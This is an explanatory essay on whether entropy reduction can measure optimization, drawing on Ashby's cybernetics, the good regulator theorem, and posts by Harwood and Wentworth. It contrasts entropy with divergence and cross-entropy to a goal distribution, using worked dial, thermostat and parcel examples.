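# Entropy reduction and steering toward preferred outcomes as measures of optimization

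## What does it mean to measure optimization, and why was entropy used?

In the theory of agents and control systems, optimization is a process that brings part of the world into a small range of states it would rarely reach otherwise. A thermostat does this to the temperature of a room, and a construction crew does it to a pile of bricks. The two differ in how much they optimize, and researchers would like to measure that difference. Such a measure would let them compare very different systems. It might also help an observer notice a strong optimizer without knowing beforehand which outcomes it steers toward.

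Dovetail, a group that works on the foundations of agency, reports that the terms around optimization have not yet settled, and counts finding a definition among its core research problems. In *Defining optimization*, the group hopes for methods to calculate an optimization's strength, robustness and target. The case for using entropy depends on the hope that one can calculate the strength without knowing the target.

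### Many starting states, few final ones

If a building crew is left alone in a closed chamber with food, beds, lighting, a power source, materials and a blueprint, it will build a house that matches the blueprint. If someone slips in at night, takes down a wall and moves the timber, the crew will repair the damage in the morning. A great many starting arrangements of the people and materials lead to the house, but houses that match the blueprint are a minute fraction of the arrangements the same atoms could take.

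Alex Flint, who gave this example, generalizes it into a definition. An optimizing system tends to evolve toward a *target configuration set* from any starting point in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps heading for the same target when something disturbs it on the way. A chamber scrambled so thoroughly that no crew is left to build anything is outside the basin. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest.

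On this definition, optimization comes in degrees. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies weakly. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system qualify more strongly, because fewer kinds of disturbance can stop it. Flint also notes that a tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead, just as persistently.

The definition requires a target set that is small relative to the basin, but it has no rule for how small. It also requires the target to be specified in advance: someone has to say which arrangements count as the house before anyone can check whether the chamber tends toward them. This choice matters a lot for measurement because undemanding targets are easy to find. A metal bar with hot and cold patches will even out from almost any starting pattern, and will do so again if someone warms one end. It meets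 the definition if "uniform temperature" is an allowed target, though few people would call it much of an optimizer.

A natural way to measure optimization is to count configurations. If the basin holds N configurations and the target set holds M, the system has narrowed the possibilities by a factor of N/M, or log₂(N/M) bits. This treats all configurations as equally likely. Entropy extends the measure to configurations with unequal probabilities, and those probabilities are the only input it needs.

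### A dial with eight positions

Suppose a dial has eight positions, which its owner ranks from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). The *default distribution*, p, gives the probability of each state if the supposed optimizer does nothing. In this example, all eight positions are equally likely by default. Of three possible controllers, A always leaves the dial at 8, B always leaves it at 1, and C leaves it at 7 or 8 with equal chance. Each controller's *achieved distribution*, p_a, gives the probability of each state when that controller acts.

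**Entropy** is the average number of bits needed to record the state under the best code for its distribution:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

The entropy under the default is −8 × (1/8) × log₂(1/8) = 3 bits, which matches the three binary digits needed to label eight positions. Under controller C the entropy is 1 bit, since one binary digit distinguishes 7 from 8. Under A or B it is 0 bits, because the position is certain. *Entropy reduction* is the entropy under the default minus the entropy under the controller.

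| Controller | Leaves the dial at | Entropy achieved | Entropy reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| B | 1 | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| C | 7 or 8 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

**Kullback–Leibler divergence**, or KL divergence, compares two distributions. It is the average number of extra bits one pays for encoding draws from P with a code built for Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

For controller C against the default, D(p_a‖p) = 2 × (1/2) × log₂[(1/2)/(1/8)] = 2 bits. The order of the arguments matters, because D(p‖p_a) is infinite here. A code built for controller C has no codeword for positions 1 to 6, which occur often under the default.

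**Cross-entropy** is the whole bill, where KL divergence is only the surcharge:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

Recording controller C's results in the three-digit code for the default costs 1 + 2 = 3 bits per reading.

In the dial example, the divergence from the default equals the entropy reduction, as it does whenever the default is uniform. With other defaults, the two can differ. Suppose the unattended dial sits at 1 half the time, at 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, halving down to 1/128 for position 7, with 1/128 for position 8 as well. The default entropy is now about 1.98 bits, so A and B both achieve a reduction of 1.98 bits. But A's divergence from the default is 7 bits, because it brings about a rare outcome, while B's is 1 bit, because its outcome would have happened half the time anyway. Neither measure uses the owner's ranking. If the unattended dial had favored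 the high positions, B would have had the larger divergence.

**Mutual information** concerns what the controller's behavior reveals about the state it started from. Let X be the dial's initial position and A the action (the letter has nothing to do with controller A). Then

I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A)

where H(X|A) is the average entropy left in X once the action is known. Take a controller that can see only whether the dial is in its lower or its upper half. If the dial is low, it turns it up four clicks; if high, it leaves it alone. Someone who learns which action it took can narrow the starting position from eight possibilities to four, so I(X;A) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The dial ends up somewhere from 5 to 8, with 2 bits of entropy. One bit of information about the state has gone along with one bit of entropy reduction.

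### Reduced compared with what?

"Entropy reduction" can refer to two subtractions. One compares the entropy of the state before and after the controller acts. The other compares the entropy of the outcome with and without the controller's action. The two give the same result for the eight-position dial because it starts out uniformly random and stays put unless someone turns it, but small changes to the dial make the results differ.

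Suppose the dial has a spring that always returns it to position 4 by evening if left alone. A controller that brings it to 8 instead reduces entropy by 3 bits over the day, but by nothing compared with the default, because the spring would have produced an equally certain result. Now suppose there is no spring, the dial starts at 8, and vibration from passing trucks will scramble it by evening if nothing intervenes. A controller that holds it at 8 all day doesn't reduce entropy over time, because entropy is zero both in the morning and at night, but it does reduce entropy by the full 3 bits compared with the default.

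Whether to compare an outcome with the starting state or with what would have happened by default depends on the question. Flint's definition looks at movement over time, so a cap that keeps water in a bottle does not make an optimizing system, because the water starts inside the target set and stays there. The default comparison is better suited to regulators, which mostly hold a variable steady against disturbance. A before-and-after measure gives a thermostat little or no credit for maintaining the temperature of a room that is already warm enough. The default comparison would also credit the bottle cap with a good deal of entropy reduction, which can look like a flaw. It also requires someone to say what would have happened without the controller, which may be far from obvious for a crew of builders or a liver.

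### The appeal of entropy

Computing an entropy reduction requires two probability distributions but no knowledge of anyone's preferences. The well-known alternative requires a preference ranking, because it scores an outcome by how unlikely chance would be to produce one ranked at least as high. An observer studying an unfamiliar machine has no such ranking, but can see which states the machine's surroundings end up in.

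Entropy reduction is also measured in a common unit, the bit. One bit is a halving of the possibilities, whether the variable is the position of a dial or the arrangement of timber on a building site. If two independent dials each have eight equally likely positions by default, fixing both reduces entropy by 3 + 3 = 6 bits. The formula uses only probabilities, so the states need not be numbers, and one can compute the entropy of a distribution over fish species as easily as over temperatures.

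Another reason to use entropy is that information theory has many inequalities about it, and several of them imply limits on what a controller can do. For instance, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd later showed that the extra entropy reduction a controller can achieve by observing the state is at most the mutual information between the state and the controller's action.

Measuring optimization by entropy doesn't require a stated goal, but an observer must still choose which variables to describe. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total physical entropy of the builders' closed chamber rises while the house goes up, since the crew burns food and gives off heat. Entropy falls only in the coarser description that tracks walls and beams. Adding irrelevant variables to a description can also raise the score. If three switches next to the dial flicker at random by default and the controller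 always turns them off, including them adds 3 bits to the controller's score, though nobody cares about the switches.

### From acceptable outcomes to minimum entropy

Cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in animals and machines, had already studied much of this subject under the name of *regulation*. Its early account began with a goal. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) uses the example of a mouse that meets a cat. The mouse can be in many states, only some of which we agree to call living, and it survives if it stays within that subset. Ashby extended this to any regulator. Disturbances threaten to drive certain *essential variables* out of a set of good states, which he wrote as η. For a water bath, the essential variable is temperature, and η might be the range from 36 to 37°C. For an automatic pilot, η is the set of positions in which yaw, pitch and roll all stay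 within limits. The regulator succeeds if every outcome falls in η. In current terms, η is a *goal set*, the set of outcomes that count as success.

Ashby said explicitly that good regulation has two parts. A thermostat must hold the temperature within close limits, and those limits must match the desired ones. Most of the theory that follows in his book concerns the first part. He imagines testing two water baths for a day each against similar disturbances and choosing the one whose temperature record gives him no information about those disturbances. On this view, a good regulator blocks the flow of *variety* (the number of distinct possibilities, or its logarithm) from the disturbances to the essential variables. The test identifies the steadier bath, but a bath that held steady at the wrong temperature, say 20°C, would produce an equally uninformative record, so the buyer must also check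 the temperature.

Ashby makes the same division in arguing for his best-known result, the *law of requisite variety*. He sets up a game in which the disturbance picks a row of a table, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. In one of his tables, with five rows and four columns, whether the regulator can win depends on which outcome it needs. It can always force *a* or *d*, but it cannot guarantee *b*, because two of the rows have no *b* in them, and it can never get *c*, which is not in the table.

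To prove something general, Ashby drops that question. He considers tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice and asks how few distinct outcomes the regulator can manage, "ignoring for the moment any idea of a target". Any one outcome appears at most once per column, so with c columns at most c rows can share it, and r rows must produce at least r/c different outcomes. With nine disturbances and three moves, the regulator cannot get below three. In terms of entropy, for a regulator whose move is a definite function of the disturbance:

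H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(move)

The half-sighted controller of the dial is exactly at this limit, because 3 bits of disturbance minus 1 bit of variety in its moves leaves 2 bits in the outcome. The limit applies to how far a regulator can narrow the outcomes, regardless of which outcomes remain. To define success, Ashby returns after the theorem to η, the set of acceptable outcomes, and again describes a successful regulator as one that keeps all the outcomes inside it.

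Fourteen years later, Conant and Ashby (1970) dropped the acceptable set from the definition. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, they start with the familiar set Z of possible outcomes and subset G of good ones. In their example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant, G contains the events in which the shot hits the bird. They then list two other criteria of success, a small root-mean-square of the outcomes on a numerical scale and a small entropy H(Z). They adopt the entropy criterion and define successful regulation as minimal H(Z), because entropy still applies when one can classify outcomes but not measure them, as with the species of fish in a trawl.

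Conant and Ashby remark that the criteria tend to be similar on an additive scale, since complete constancy makes both the entropy and the root-mean-square zero. This is true if one measures deviations from the outcomes' own average, but not if one measures them from a set point. For example, a bath that stays at exactly 30°C when its owner wants 36.5°C has zero entropy and a root-mean-square error of 6.5 degrees. Conant and Ashby concede that mathematicians can devise examples in which the criteria differ, and a thermostat with the wrong setting is a simple one.

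The new criterion led to the *good regulator theorem*. Among regulators that minimize H(Z), the simplest take one definite action for each state of the system. This is the rather thin sense in which such a regulator "is a model" of the system. To prove the theorem, suppose an optimal regulator, on finding the dial at 3, sometimes turns it to 7 and sometimes to 8. Shifting a little probability from the less common of these outcomes to the more common one makes the outcome distribution more uneven and lowers its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore get the same outcome every time it meets a given state. If several actions lead to that outcome, the regulator can use just one of them without changing H(Z).

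Early in the proof, Conant and Ashby mention that very different outcome distributions may share the same minimal entropy. They set this possibility aside because it "would merely complicate this proof", which is reasonable for the proof itself. Controllers A and B produce two such distributions, and the theorem's conclusion holds for both because each controller can do its job by turning the dial by an amount that depends only on the starting position. But since the definition no longer includes G, the controller that always leaves the dial in its worst position counts as just as good a regulator as the one that always leaves it in its best position.

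## Why can entropy reduction not tell a wanted outcome from an unwanted one?

Entropy depends only on how much probability each state has. Its formula adds up one term for each state, and the order of addition does not matter. Rearranging the numbers on the dial therefore leaves every entropy unchanged, even if the best position ends up where the worst one was.

To put this formally, let π be a permutation of the states, a rule that gives every state a new label and never gives two states the same one. Let πP be the distribution that gives π(x) the probability that P gave x. Then

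H(πP) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x) = H(P)

If π swaps positions 1 and 8, it turns controller A into controller B, and the score stays at 3 bits. Any other formula built from entropies would also fail to distinguish them, because its inputs would be the same for both. Reversing the whole scale turns controller C into one that leaves the dial at 1 or 2, and the score stays at 2 bits. A controller's score is the same under all 40,320 possible rankings of the eight positions.

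A large entropy reduction also allows a worse average result than a small one. With a uniform default, a controller that reduces entropy by 0 bits must leave all eight positions equally likely, so the average position is 4.5. A controller that reduces it by 3 bits always produces the same position, which could be any of the eight, including the worst.

### Divergence from the default

The KL divergence from the default, D(p_a‖p), compares what the controller brought about with what would have happened anyway, but it also fails to distinguish wanted from unwanted outcomes when the default makes n states equally likely. Every state then has code length log₂ n, so the divergence is log₂ n − H(p_a). This equals the entropy reduction, so the relabeling argument applies here too.

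With any other default, a high divergence goes with rarity, as it did when the unattended dial favored the low positions. The largest possible divergence belongs to a controller that always produces the least probable state. Suppose a house has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year. An arsonist who makes sure that it burns achieves a divergence of log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. A watchman who makes sure that it does not burn achieves log₂(1/0.999), about 0.0014 bits. (Their entropy reductions are equal, at about 0.011 bits each.)

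Wanted states, such as a finished house, are also often rare by default, so a building crew that does good work gets a high divergence. But high divergence no longer distinguishes good work from bad if the worst outcome is at least as rare by default as the best. If the unattended dial sits at 1 on one evening in 64 and at 8 equally often, controllers A and B both score 6 bits.

### Improvements that score zero or less

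The relabeling argument shows that a bad outcome can score as high as a good one. A good outcome can also score zero, as when everyone knows that the dial is at 1 and someone moves it to 8. The entropy is 0 bits before and after, so the largest possible improvement on the owner's ranking counts as no optimization. If the dial instead ends up at 5, 6, 7 or 8 with equal probability, the entropy rises by 2 bits, even though every possible result is better than the starting position.

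| Change to the dial | Entropy before | Entropy after | Entropy reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be at 1, moved to 8 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Known to be at 1, moved to 5, 6, 7 or 8 with equal chance | 0 bits | 2 bits | −2 bits |
| Known to be at 8, moved to 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Equally likely at 5, 6, 7 or 8, moved to 1 | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Comparing with the default gives the same numbers if the dial would have stayed where it was. The divergence from the default doesn't distinguish wanted outcomes from unwanted ones either. It is infinite both for a move from 1 to 8 and for a move from 1 to 2, because the default gives positions 8 and 2 zero probability.

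Suppose a mechanic works on a car that certainly won't start. If the repair always succeeds, the entropy of "starts or doesn't start" stays at 0 bits, and if it succeeds nine times in ten, the entropy rises to about 0.47 bits. The starting state becomes uncertain if the measure covers many cars, some of which start and some of which don't. A mechanic who fixes every car then gets a positive score, but a saboteur who disables every car gets the same score.

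Minimizing entropy can even require the worse result. A commenter on John Wentworth's post *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), which repairs several weaknesses in Conant and Ashby's theorem, imagined an environment in which the streets tend to fill with garbage. The regulator can try to keep them clean, but because of random influences it won't always succeed. If it does nothing, the streets will certainly be full of garbage. If trying kept them clean 80% of the time, the outcome would have an entropy of about 0.72 bits, against 0 bits for doing nothing, so the idle regulator would be the "good" one.

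### The thermostat at 40°C

Alfred Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the theorem to regulators that observe only part of their environment and whose actions have partly random effects. It keeps Conant and Ashby's criterion of minimal entropy. A reader objected in the comments that this criterion requires a narrow distribution but doesn't specify where it should be centered, so meeting it doesn't look like anything one would call regulation.

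Harwood replied that he was using "regulator" loosely, to mean something that restricts the range of outcomes. He later gave the example of a thermostat that could average 25°C by letting the room's temperature range evenly from −25°C to 75°C, and said a better thermostat would keep it in a narrow band around 25°C. The critic answered that "a worse thermostat will achieve an equally low entropy distribution around 40C."

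For a temperature spread evenly over a range, narrowing the range from 100 degrees to one reduces entropy by log₂(100/1), or about 6.6 bits. The formula uses only the widths of the ranges, so the reduction is the same whether the remaining degree runs from 24.5°C to 25.5°C or from 39.5°C to 40.5°C. A thermostat that keeps the room between 24°C and 26°C reduces entropy by about 5.6 bits, one bit less than a thermostat that keeps it within half a degree of 40°C, even if 25°C is the temperature people want.

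Measuring divergence from a realistic default makes the problem worse, because an unwanted outcome can score higher than a wanted one. Suppose the unheated room's temperature follows a bell curve centered on 15°C with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Holding the room within half a degree of 25°C gives a divergence of about 6.5 bits, while holding it within half a degree of 40°C gives about 21.7 bits, because an unheated room would almost never get that hot.

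Harwood didn't dispute the arithmetic. His earlier explainer, *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), already included a thermostat that steers a room to 350°F, an example he credits to Scholten, and noted that it still counts as a "good" regulator. In the later exchange he suggested that "Good Entropy-Reducer Theorem" might be a better name, though he thought it was too late to change it. A commenter under Wentworth's post had made the similar point that a "good regulator" in this sense is good at keeping the output regular, and that Conant and Ashby never claimed this was the same as maximizing utility. The 40°C thermostat is still a counterexample to entropy reduction as a measure of how well something steers, but on this reading it is not a counterexample to the theorem.

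The underlying disagreement was over whether entropy reduction is worth studying. The critic was thinking of practical control systems and thought the theorem useless. Harwood conceded that it probably didn't help with building thermostats, but said he was interested in optimization and gave two reasons to care about entropy there.

### A component of utility maximization

One of Harwood's reasons is that reducing entropy can be thought of as a component of maximizing utility. The thermostat example shows the sense in which this is right. If the owner's loss is the squared distance between the room's temperature and 25°C, the average loss is the variance of the temperature plus the squared distance between its mean and 25°C.

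| Temperature range | Variance | Squared distance of the mean from 25°C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5°C to 25.5°C | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 39.5°C to 40.5°C | 0.08 | 225 | 225.08 |
| −25°C to 75°C | 833.33 | 0 | 833.33 |
| 59.5°C to 60.5°C | 0.08 | 1,225 | 1,225.08 |

Under this loss function, the thermostat stuck at 40°C is better than the one that lets the room range over 100 degrees. With the mean held fixed, less variance always lowers the loss, even when the setting is wrong. Expected utility in general splits in a comparable way, into an entropy term and a term for the mismatch with a goal distribution. Reporting only the entropy omits the mismatch term, which can be large enough to reverse the ranking, as it is for the thermostat stuck at 60°C.

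Lowering entropy can also mean giving up outcomes that the owner prefers. Harwood's post explains part of the reason. A regulator can maximize expected utility by doing the best thing in each situation separately, but it can't always minimize entropy that way, because outcomes that are each certain in their own situation can add up to a spread-out distribution overall. Suppose the dial's top position jams on half of all mornings, at random. A controller can bring the dial to 8 or 1 on a free morning, and to 7 or 1 on a jammed morning. The owner would like 8 on free mornings and 7 on jammed ones, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The controller can get 0 bits only by leaving the dial at 1 every day.

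Wentworth defended the entropy criterion differently, in reply to the commenter who brought up the garbage-filled streets. The theorem hardly restricts which variable's entropy the regulator minimizes, so one can pick a variable with the preferences built in. For the dial, that variable could be a record of coin flips, with no flips when the dial ends up at 8, one at 7, two at 6, and so on down to seven at 1. The record's entropy is then 0 bits under controller A and 7 bits under controller B, as the owner would want.

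This version isn't quite right when the outcome is uncertain. Controller C produces an empty record half the time, heads a quarter of the time and tails a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. A controller that always leaves the dial at 7 has an entropy of only 1 bit, though its average position is lower. Another commenter found that the randomness attached to an outcome must also depend on how probable the regulator makes that outcome, and called this "a bit weird", since that probability is what the regulator is controlling. With this correction the construction works mathematically, but it still requires the ranking, because whoever decides how many coins go with each position must already know the ranking.

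### Necessary but not sufficient

Harwood's other reason is that reducing entropy is often necessary for achieving a goal, but not sufficient. If n states are equally likely by default and a controller must always produce one of m acceptable ones, the entropy afterwards is at most log₂ m, so the reduction is at least log₂(n/m). For example, always leaving the dial in one of its top two positions requires a reduction of at least 2 bits.

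A low score can therefore rule out success. If a controller reduces the entropy of a uniformly random dial by only 1 bit, it does not always reach 7 or 8. A high score rules out very little, because a controller that always reaches 1 or 2 can score just as high as one that always reaches 7 or 8.

Harwood's "often" is also necessary, because the requirement doesn't always hold. It disappears when the starting state is certain, as with the car that won't start, and it can reverse when the goal is itself a spread of outcomes. For example, a casino's shuffling machine takes a deck in a known order and, if it works perfectly, leaves every order equally likely. This raises the deck's entropy by about 226 bits, and a smaller increase would mean a worse shuffle.

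### Entropy as capacity

Entropy can be defended differently if it measures how much optimization a system can do, rather than how much it has done. Such a measure doesn't need to tell wanted outcomes from unwanted ones, just as a fuel gauge doesn't need to show where the car is going. Daniel C develops this idea in a post on algorithmic thermodynamics, which describes physical states by the length of the shortest program that can print them. The post wasn't written to answer the thermostat objection, but its account of capacity is the most detailed basis for an answer.

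It begins with a constraint from physics. The microscopic laws are reversible, so two different starting states of a closed system never lead to the same final state. Total entropy does not fall, as with the builders' closed chamber, so an optimizer can lower the entropy only of some chosen part of the world. Daniel C lists three ways to do so:

- The optimizer can release waste heat, which raises the entropy of the surroundings.
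- It can measure the subsystem and take the entropy into its own memory.
- It can use information that it already has about the subsystem, in which case entropy need not rise anywhere else.

The standard illustration of measurement is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that operates a small door between the two halves of a container of gas. It lets molecules through to the right but not back, until they are all on the right and the entropy of the gas has fallen. A molecule now on the right may have started there or come through the door, and because the laws of physics are reversible, some trace of which happened must survive. That trace is in the demon's memory, whose entropy rises by at least as much as the entropy of the gas falls.

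To see how existing information can take the place of waste heat, suppose that a notebook already contains the position of a randomly set dial. The notebook and the dial each have 3 bits of entropy. Together they also have only 3, because either one determines the other:

H(notebook, dial) = 3 + 3 − I(notebook; dial) = 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits

Someone reads the notebook and turns the dial to 8. The dial now has 0 bits of entropy and the notebook still has 3, so the total is unchanged. The notebook would have been equally useful for turning the dial to 1.

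Daniel C equates the demon's remaining capacity with its free memory. In a memory made of a row of binary cells, the record comes first, then a 1 that marks its end, then zeros, which are the free cells. A demon with 31 cells can store the positions of ten eight-position dials, at 3 bits each, and then has no free cells left to measure an eleventh.

This capacity should be a fact about the demon, but Daniel C points out that ordinary entropy makes it seem to depend on the observer. Entropy requires a probability distribution, so if an observer's beliefs about the memory changed, the demon's ability to sort molecules would seem to change too. The post therefore uses *algorithmic entropy*, which in the simplest case is the length of the shortest program that prints the state. If a thousand dials all stand at 4, the demon can replace its 3,000-bit record with a short program that prints "4"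 a thousand times, which frees most of its memory. The length depends somewhat on the programming language, though Daniel C cites an argument that the effect is small for realistic computers. Ordinary entropy then becomes the expected capacity when the state comes from a known distribution.

This is plausible as an account of capacity, and it yields limits that hold for any goal. A demon with 31 cells, no way to release heat and no prior information cannot reliably set eleven random dials all to 8, or all to 1. But if one demon sets ten dials to 8 and another sets ten dials to 1, both start with the same free memory and both end with none. The entropy reduction shows how much memory each demon used, but one has to look at the dials to find out whether their owner benefited.

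Algorithmic entropy removes one source of the zero scores because it applies to a single known state. Turning a known heap of scattered bricks into a neat stack counts as a reduction, since a short program can describe the stack. But algorithmic entropy is no better at separating wanted states from unwanted ones. The shortest program that prints "8" a thousand times is about as long as the one that prints "1" a thousand times, and in general any relabeling that a short program can carry out changes algorithmic entropy only slightly. When two known states do differ in algorithmic entropy, the simpler one has less, so replacing every book in a library with blank paper would count as an enormous reduction.

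## What does measuring against a goal distribution add?

Entropy takes no account of which states anyone wants, so the obvious repair is to add a description of the wanted states. A *goal distribution*, q, does this with probabilities: the more someone wants a state, the more probability q gives it. An observer can then compare how far the default distribution and the achieved distribution each are from q. The natural score is the fall in KL divergence to the goal:

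D(p‖q) − D(p_a‖q)

The score is zero if the controller changes nothing, positive if it moves the distribution of states closer to the goal, and negative if it moves the distribution further away. The maximum score is D(p‖q), which the controller reaches only when the achieved distribution equals q.

Relabeling the states can now change the score. If two controllers' achieved distributions differ only by a swap of positions 1 and 8, their scores differ unless q gives both positions the same probability. The score also distinguishes the two thermostats. Suppose the goal for a room's temperature is a normal distribution with a mean of 25°C and a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The thermostat that holds the room within half a degree of 40°C has a divergence about 40.6 bits larger than the one that holds it within half a degree of 25°C, although both reduce entropy equally.

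### Lost, late or on time

Suppose that, by default, a parcel sent by ordinary post is equally likely to be lost, late or on time. A *utility function*, u, assigns numbers to outcomes so that gambles can be ranked by their expected utility. The sender gives the three outcomes utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and so is indifferent between a parcel that is certainly late and a coin flip between lost and on time. Let the goal distribution be q = (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), so that each extra unit of utility doubles the probability.

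The ordinary post has a divergence of about 0.222 bits from this goal. A courier who loses every parcel has a divergence of log₂ 7, or about 2.807 bits, one who always delivers late has 1.807 bits, and one who always delivers on time has 0.807. All three couriers reduce entropy by the same 1.585 bits, but ranking them by divergence, lowest first, matches the sender's preferences. Divergence also works when the starting outcome is certain. If a parcel would definitely have been lost and a courier delivers it on time, the entropy reduction is zero, but the divergence falls by 2 bits.

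The score therefore distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, but it gives the best courier 0.222 − 0.807 = −0.585 bits, which rates perfect service as worse than doing nothing. The ordinary post scores higher even though it loses a third of all parcels. The highest possible score goes to a courier whose results match the frequencies in q, with one parcel in seven lost and two in seven late.

The figure of 1/7 came from a rule for turning utilities into probabilities. The score uses it as a target, although the sender never asked for one parcel in seven to be lost.

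### From utility to code length

The rule comes from *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021), in which John Wentworth uses it to restate expected utility in terms of codes. He borrows Flint's house-building example and imagines a code designed for a world that probably contains a house. The code has short codewords for arrangements with a house and long ones for piles of lumber, so building the house shortens the description of the world. Wentworth proposes that optimizing a system means reducing the average number of bits needed to describe it in some particular code of this kind.

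To derive the equivalence, start from the fact that the best code for q spends −log₂ q(x) bits on state x. The code should spend fewer bits on better states, in exact proportion to their utility. This requires

log₂ q(x) = αu(x) + β

where α is a positive number that sets how many bits a unit of utility is worth, and β is a constant. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant leaves its ranking of gambles unchanged, so αu + β represents the same preferences as u. Raising 2 to the power of each side gives q(x) = 2^β × 2^(αu(x)). These values are always positive. To be probabilities they must also sum to 1, which fixes β:

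q(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^(αu(x))

For the parcel with α = 1, the powers of two are 1, 2 and 4, so Z = 7.

The remaining step is to average the code length over the outcomes that the controller produces:

H(p_a, q) = log₂ Z − α E[u]

Here E[u] is the expected utility under the achieved distribution. Neither Z nor α depends on what the controller does, so lowering the cross-entropy is the same as raising expected utility. Conversely, any q that gives every state some probability defines a utility function, log₂ q(x).

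The quantity to minimize, cross-entropy, equals H(p_a) + D(p_a‖q). Wentworth describes reducing the first term as making the world more predictable, and reducing the second as making it resemble the model q. In a reply to a commenter, he explains that p_a is an outside observer's model of the world and q describes what the world is being pushed toward, so neither has to be a belief of the optimizer.

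| Parcel service | Expected utility | Entropy | Divergence to q | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post (default) | 1 | 1.585 | 0.222 | 1.807 |
| Always lost | 0 | 0 | 2.807 | 2.807 |
| Always late | 1 | 0 | 1.807 | 1.807 |
| Always on time | 2 | 0 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Matches q | 1.429 | 1.379 | 0 | 1.379 |

The best courier cuts cross-entropy from about 1.81 to 0.81 bits, and the fall of exactly 1 bit equals the gain in expected utility. Over the same change, divergence rises from about 0.22 to 0.81. The two scores differ by the entropy reduction:

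fall in divergence = fall in cross-entropy − entropy reduction

The best courier's divergence score is 1 − 1.585 = −0.585. The 1.585 bits subtracted are the courier's entropy reduction, which the original proposal counted as the whole achievement. The divergence score instead penalizes the courier for being predictable.

An anonymous commenter on Wentworth's post thought that the split added little. If the controller can bring about any distribution, its best choice is to make the top-ranked state certain, so the entropy is zero and "it's all about the entropy term." Wentworth replied that the divergence determines which state the controller should make certain. The table supports this, since three of the services have zero entropy and only their divergences distinguish them. But the commenter was right that the two terms don't trade off, because a controller that can choose any distribution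 never gives up expected utility to reduce the divergence.

The derivation also assumes that Z is finite, which it may not be if there are infinitely many states. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, asked how a code could represent someone who always wants more paperclips, since a code length can't fall below zero while the utility has no upper limit. Wentworth suggested capping the number of paperclips, computing the code lengths, and then raising the cap. Every code length grows without limit as the cap rises, but the code lengths for n and n + 1 paperclips still differ by α bits. Cross-entropies can therefore still be compared, and the equivalence with expected utility still holds. But optimization can no longer be described as bringing the world closer to a goal distribution, because no such distribution exists in the limit.

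### When the two scores agree

If the available policies all leave the same entropy, cross-entropy and divergence differ only by a constant, so they rank the policies identically. This is why divergence ranked the three couriers correctly. Its only error was in ranking them against the ordinary post, which has more entropy. Wentworth mentions thermodynamics as a field where the entropy may be impossible to reduce. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) describes many objectives for artificial agents as divergences to a target, and makes the same point about an agent's sensory inputs. If their entropy is constant, matching the target reduces to seeking the inputs that the target makes most probable.

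When the entropy can vary, Wentworth makes it constant by adding variables to the description. Suppose a controller can set a variable either by flipping a coin or by rolling a die. In the enlarged description, the coin flip and the roll both always happen, and both results are recorded. The controller only chooses which result to copy into that variable, so the entropy of the full record is the same either way. The enlarged goal distribution is uniform over the added variables, which expresses indifference to them.

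In the parcel example, suppose a three-sided die is rolled for every delivery. Under the ordinary post, the roll determines whether the parcel is lost, late or on time. The best courier ignores the die and delivers on time. The record of die and parcel now has an entropy of 1.585 bits in both cases. Its divergence from the enlarged goal is 1.807 bits for the ordinary post and 0.807 bits for the courier, so the divergence falls by 1 bit, as does the cross-entropy. Adding the die raises the ordinary post's divergence by 1.585 bits because its parcels depend on the die, while the two are independent under the enlarged goal.

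Edouard Harris, a commenter, wrote a formal version in which the added variable is independent of the original, and Wentworth confirmed it. The total entropy in that version stays fixed only if the added variable is noisier whenever the original is more predictable.

The trick works mathematically for any expected utility problem. It changes the description until divergence has to give the same answer as cross-entropy, so it doesn't show that the simple divergence score was right. An observer who wants the cross-entropy answer can compute it directly.

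### When the spread is part of the goal

Divergence is a better measure than cross-entropy for the casino's card shuffler. The machine's goal is a uniform distribution over all the orders of a deck. The best code for that distribution uses about 226 bits for every order, so the cross-entropy is about 226 bits whatever the machine does. The divergence is about 226 bits for a deck in a known order and falls to zero for a perfect shuffle.

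The cross-entropy fails here because the casino wants a mixture of deck orders, which is a preference about the distribution. Expected utility can't represent that preference, at least when each outcome is a single order of the deck. It is an average, and an average never exceeds the largest value in it, so some single order always does at least as well as any mixture.

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) examine this difference in *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control*. Their *evidence objective* is to maximize the average log-probability under q, which is the same as minimizing cross-entropy, and their *divergence objective* is to minimize D(p_a‖q). In a simulation, they combined two bell curves, centered at 1 and 4, into a goal distribution, then optimized the centers and widths of an achieved distribution of the same general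 form. The achieved distribution collapsed into an extremely sharp peak at the goal's highest point under the evidence objective, but reproduced both bell curves almost exactly under the divergence objective. The two objectives coincide in the limit where the goal is a single sharp peak.

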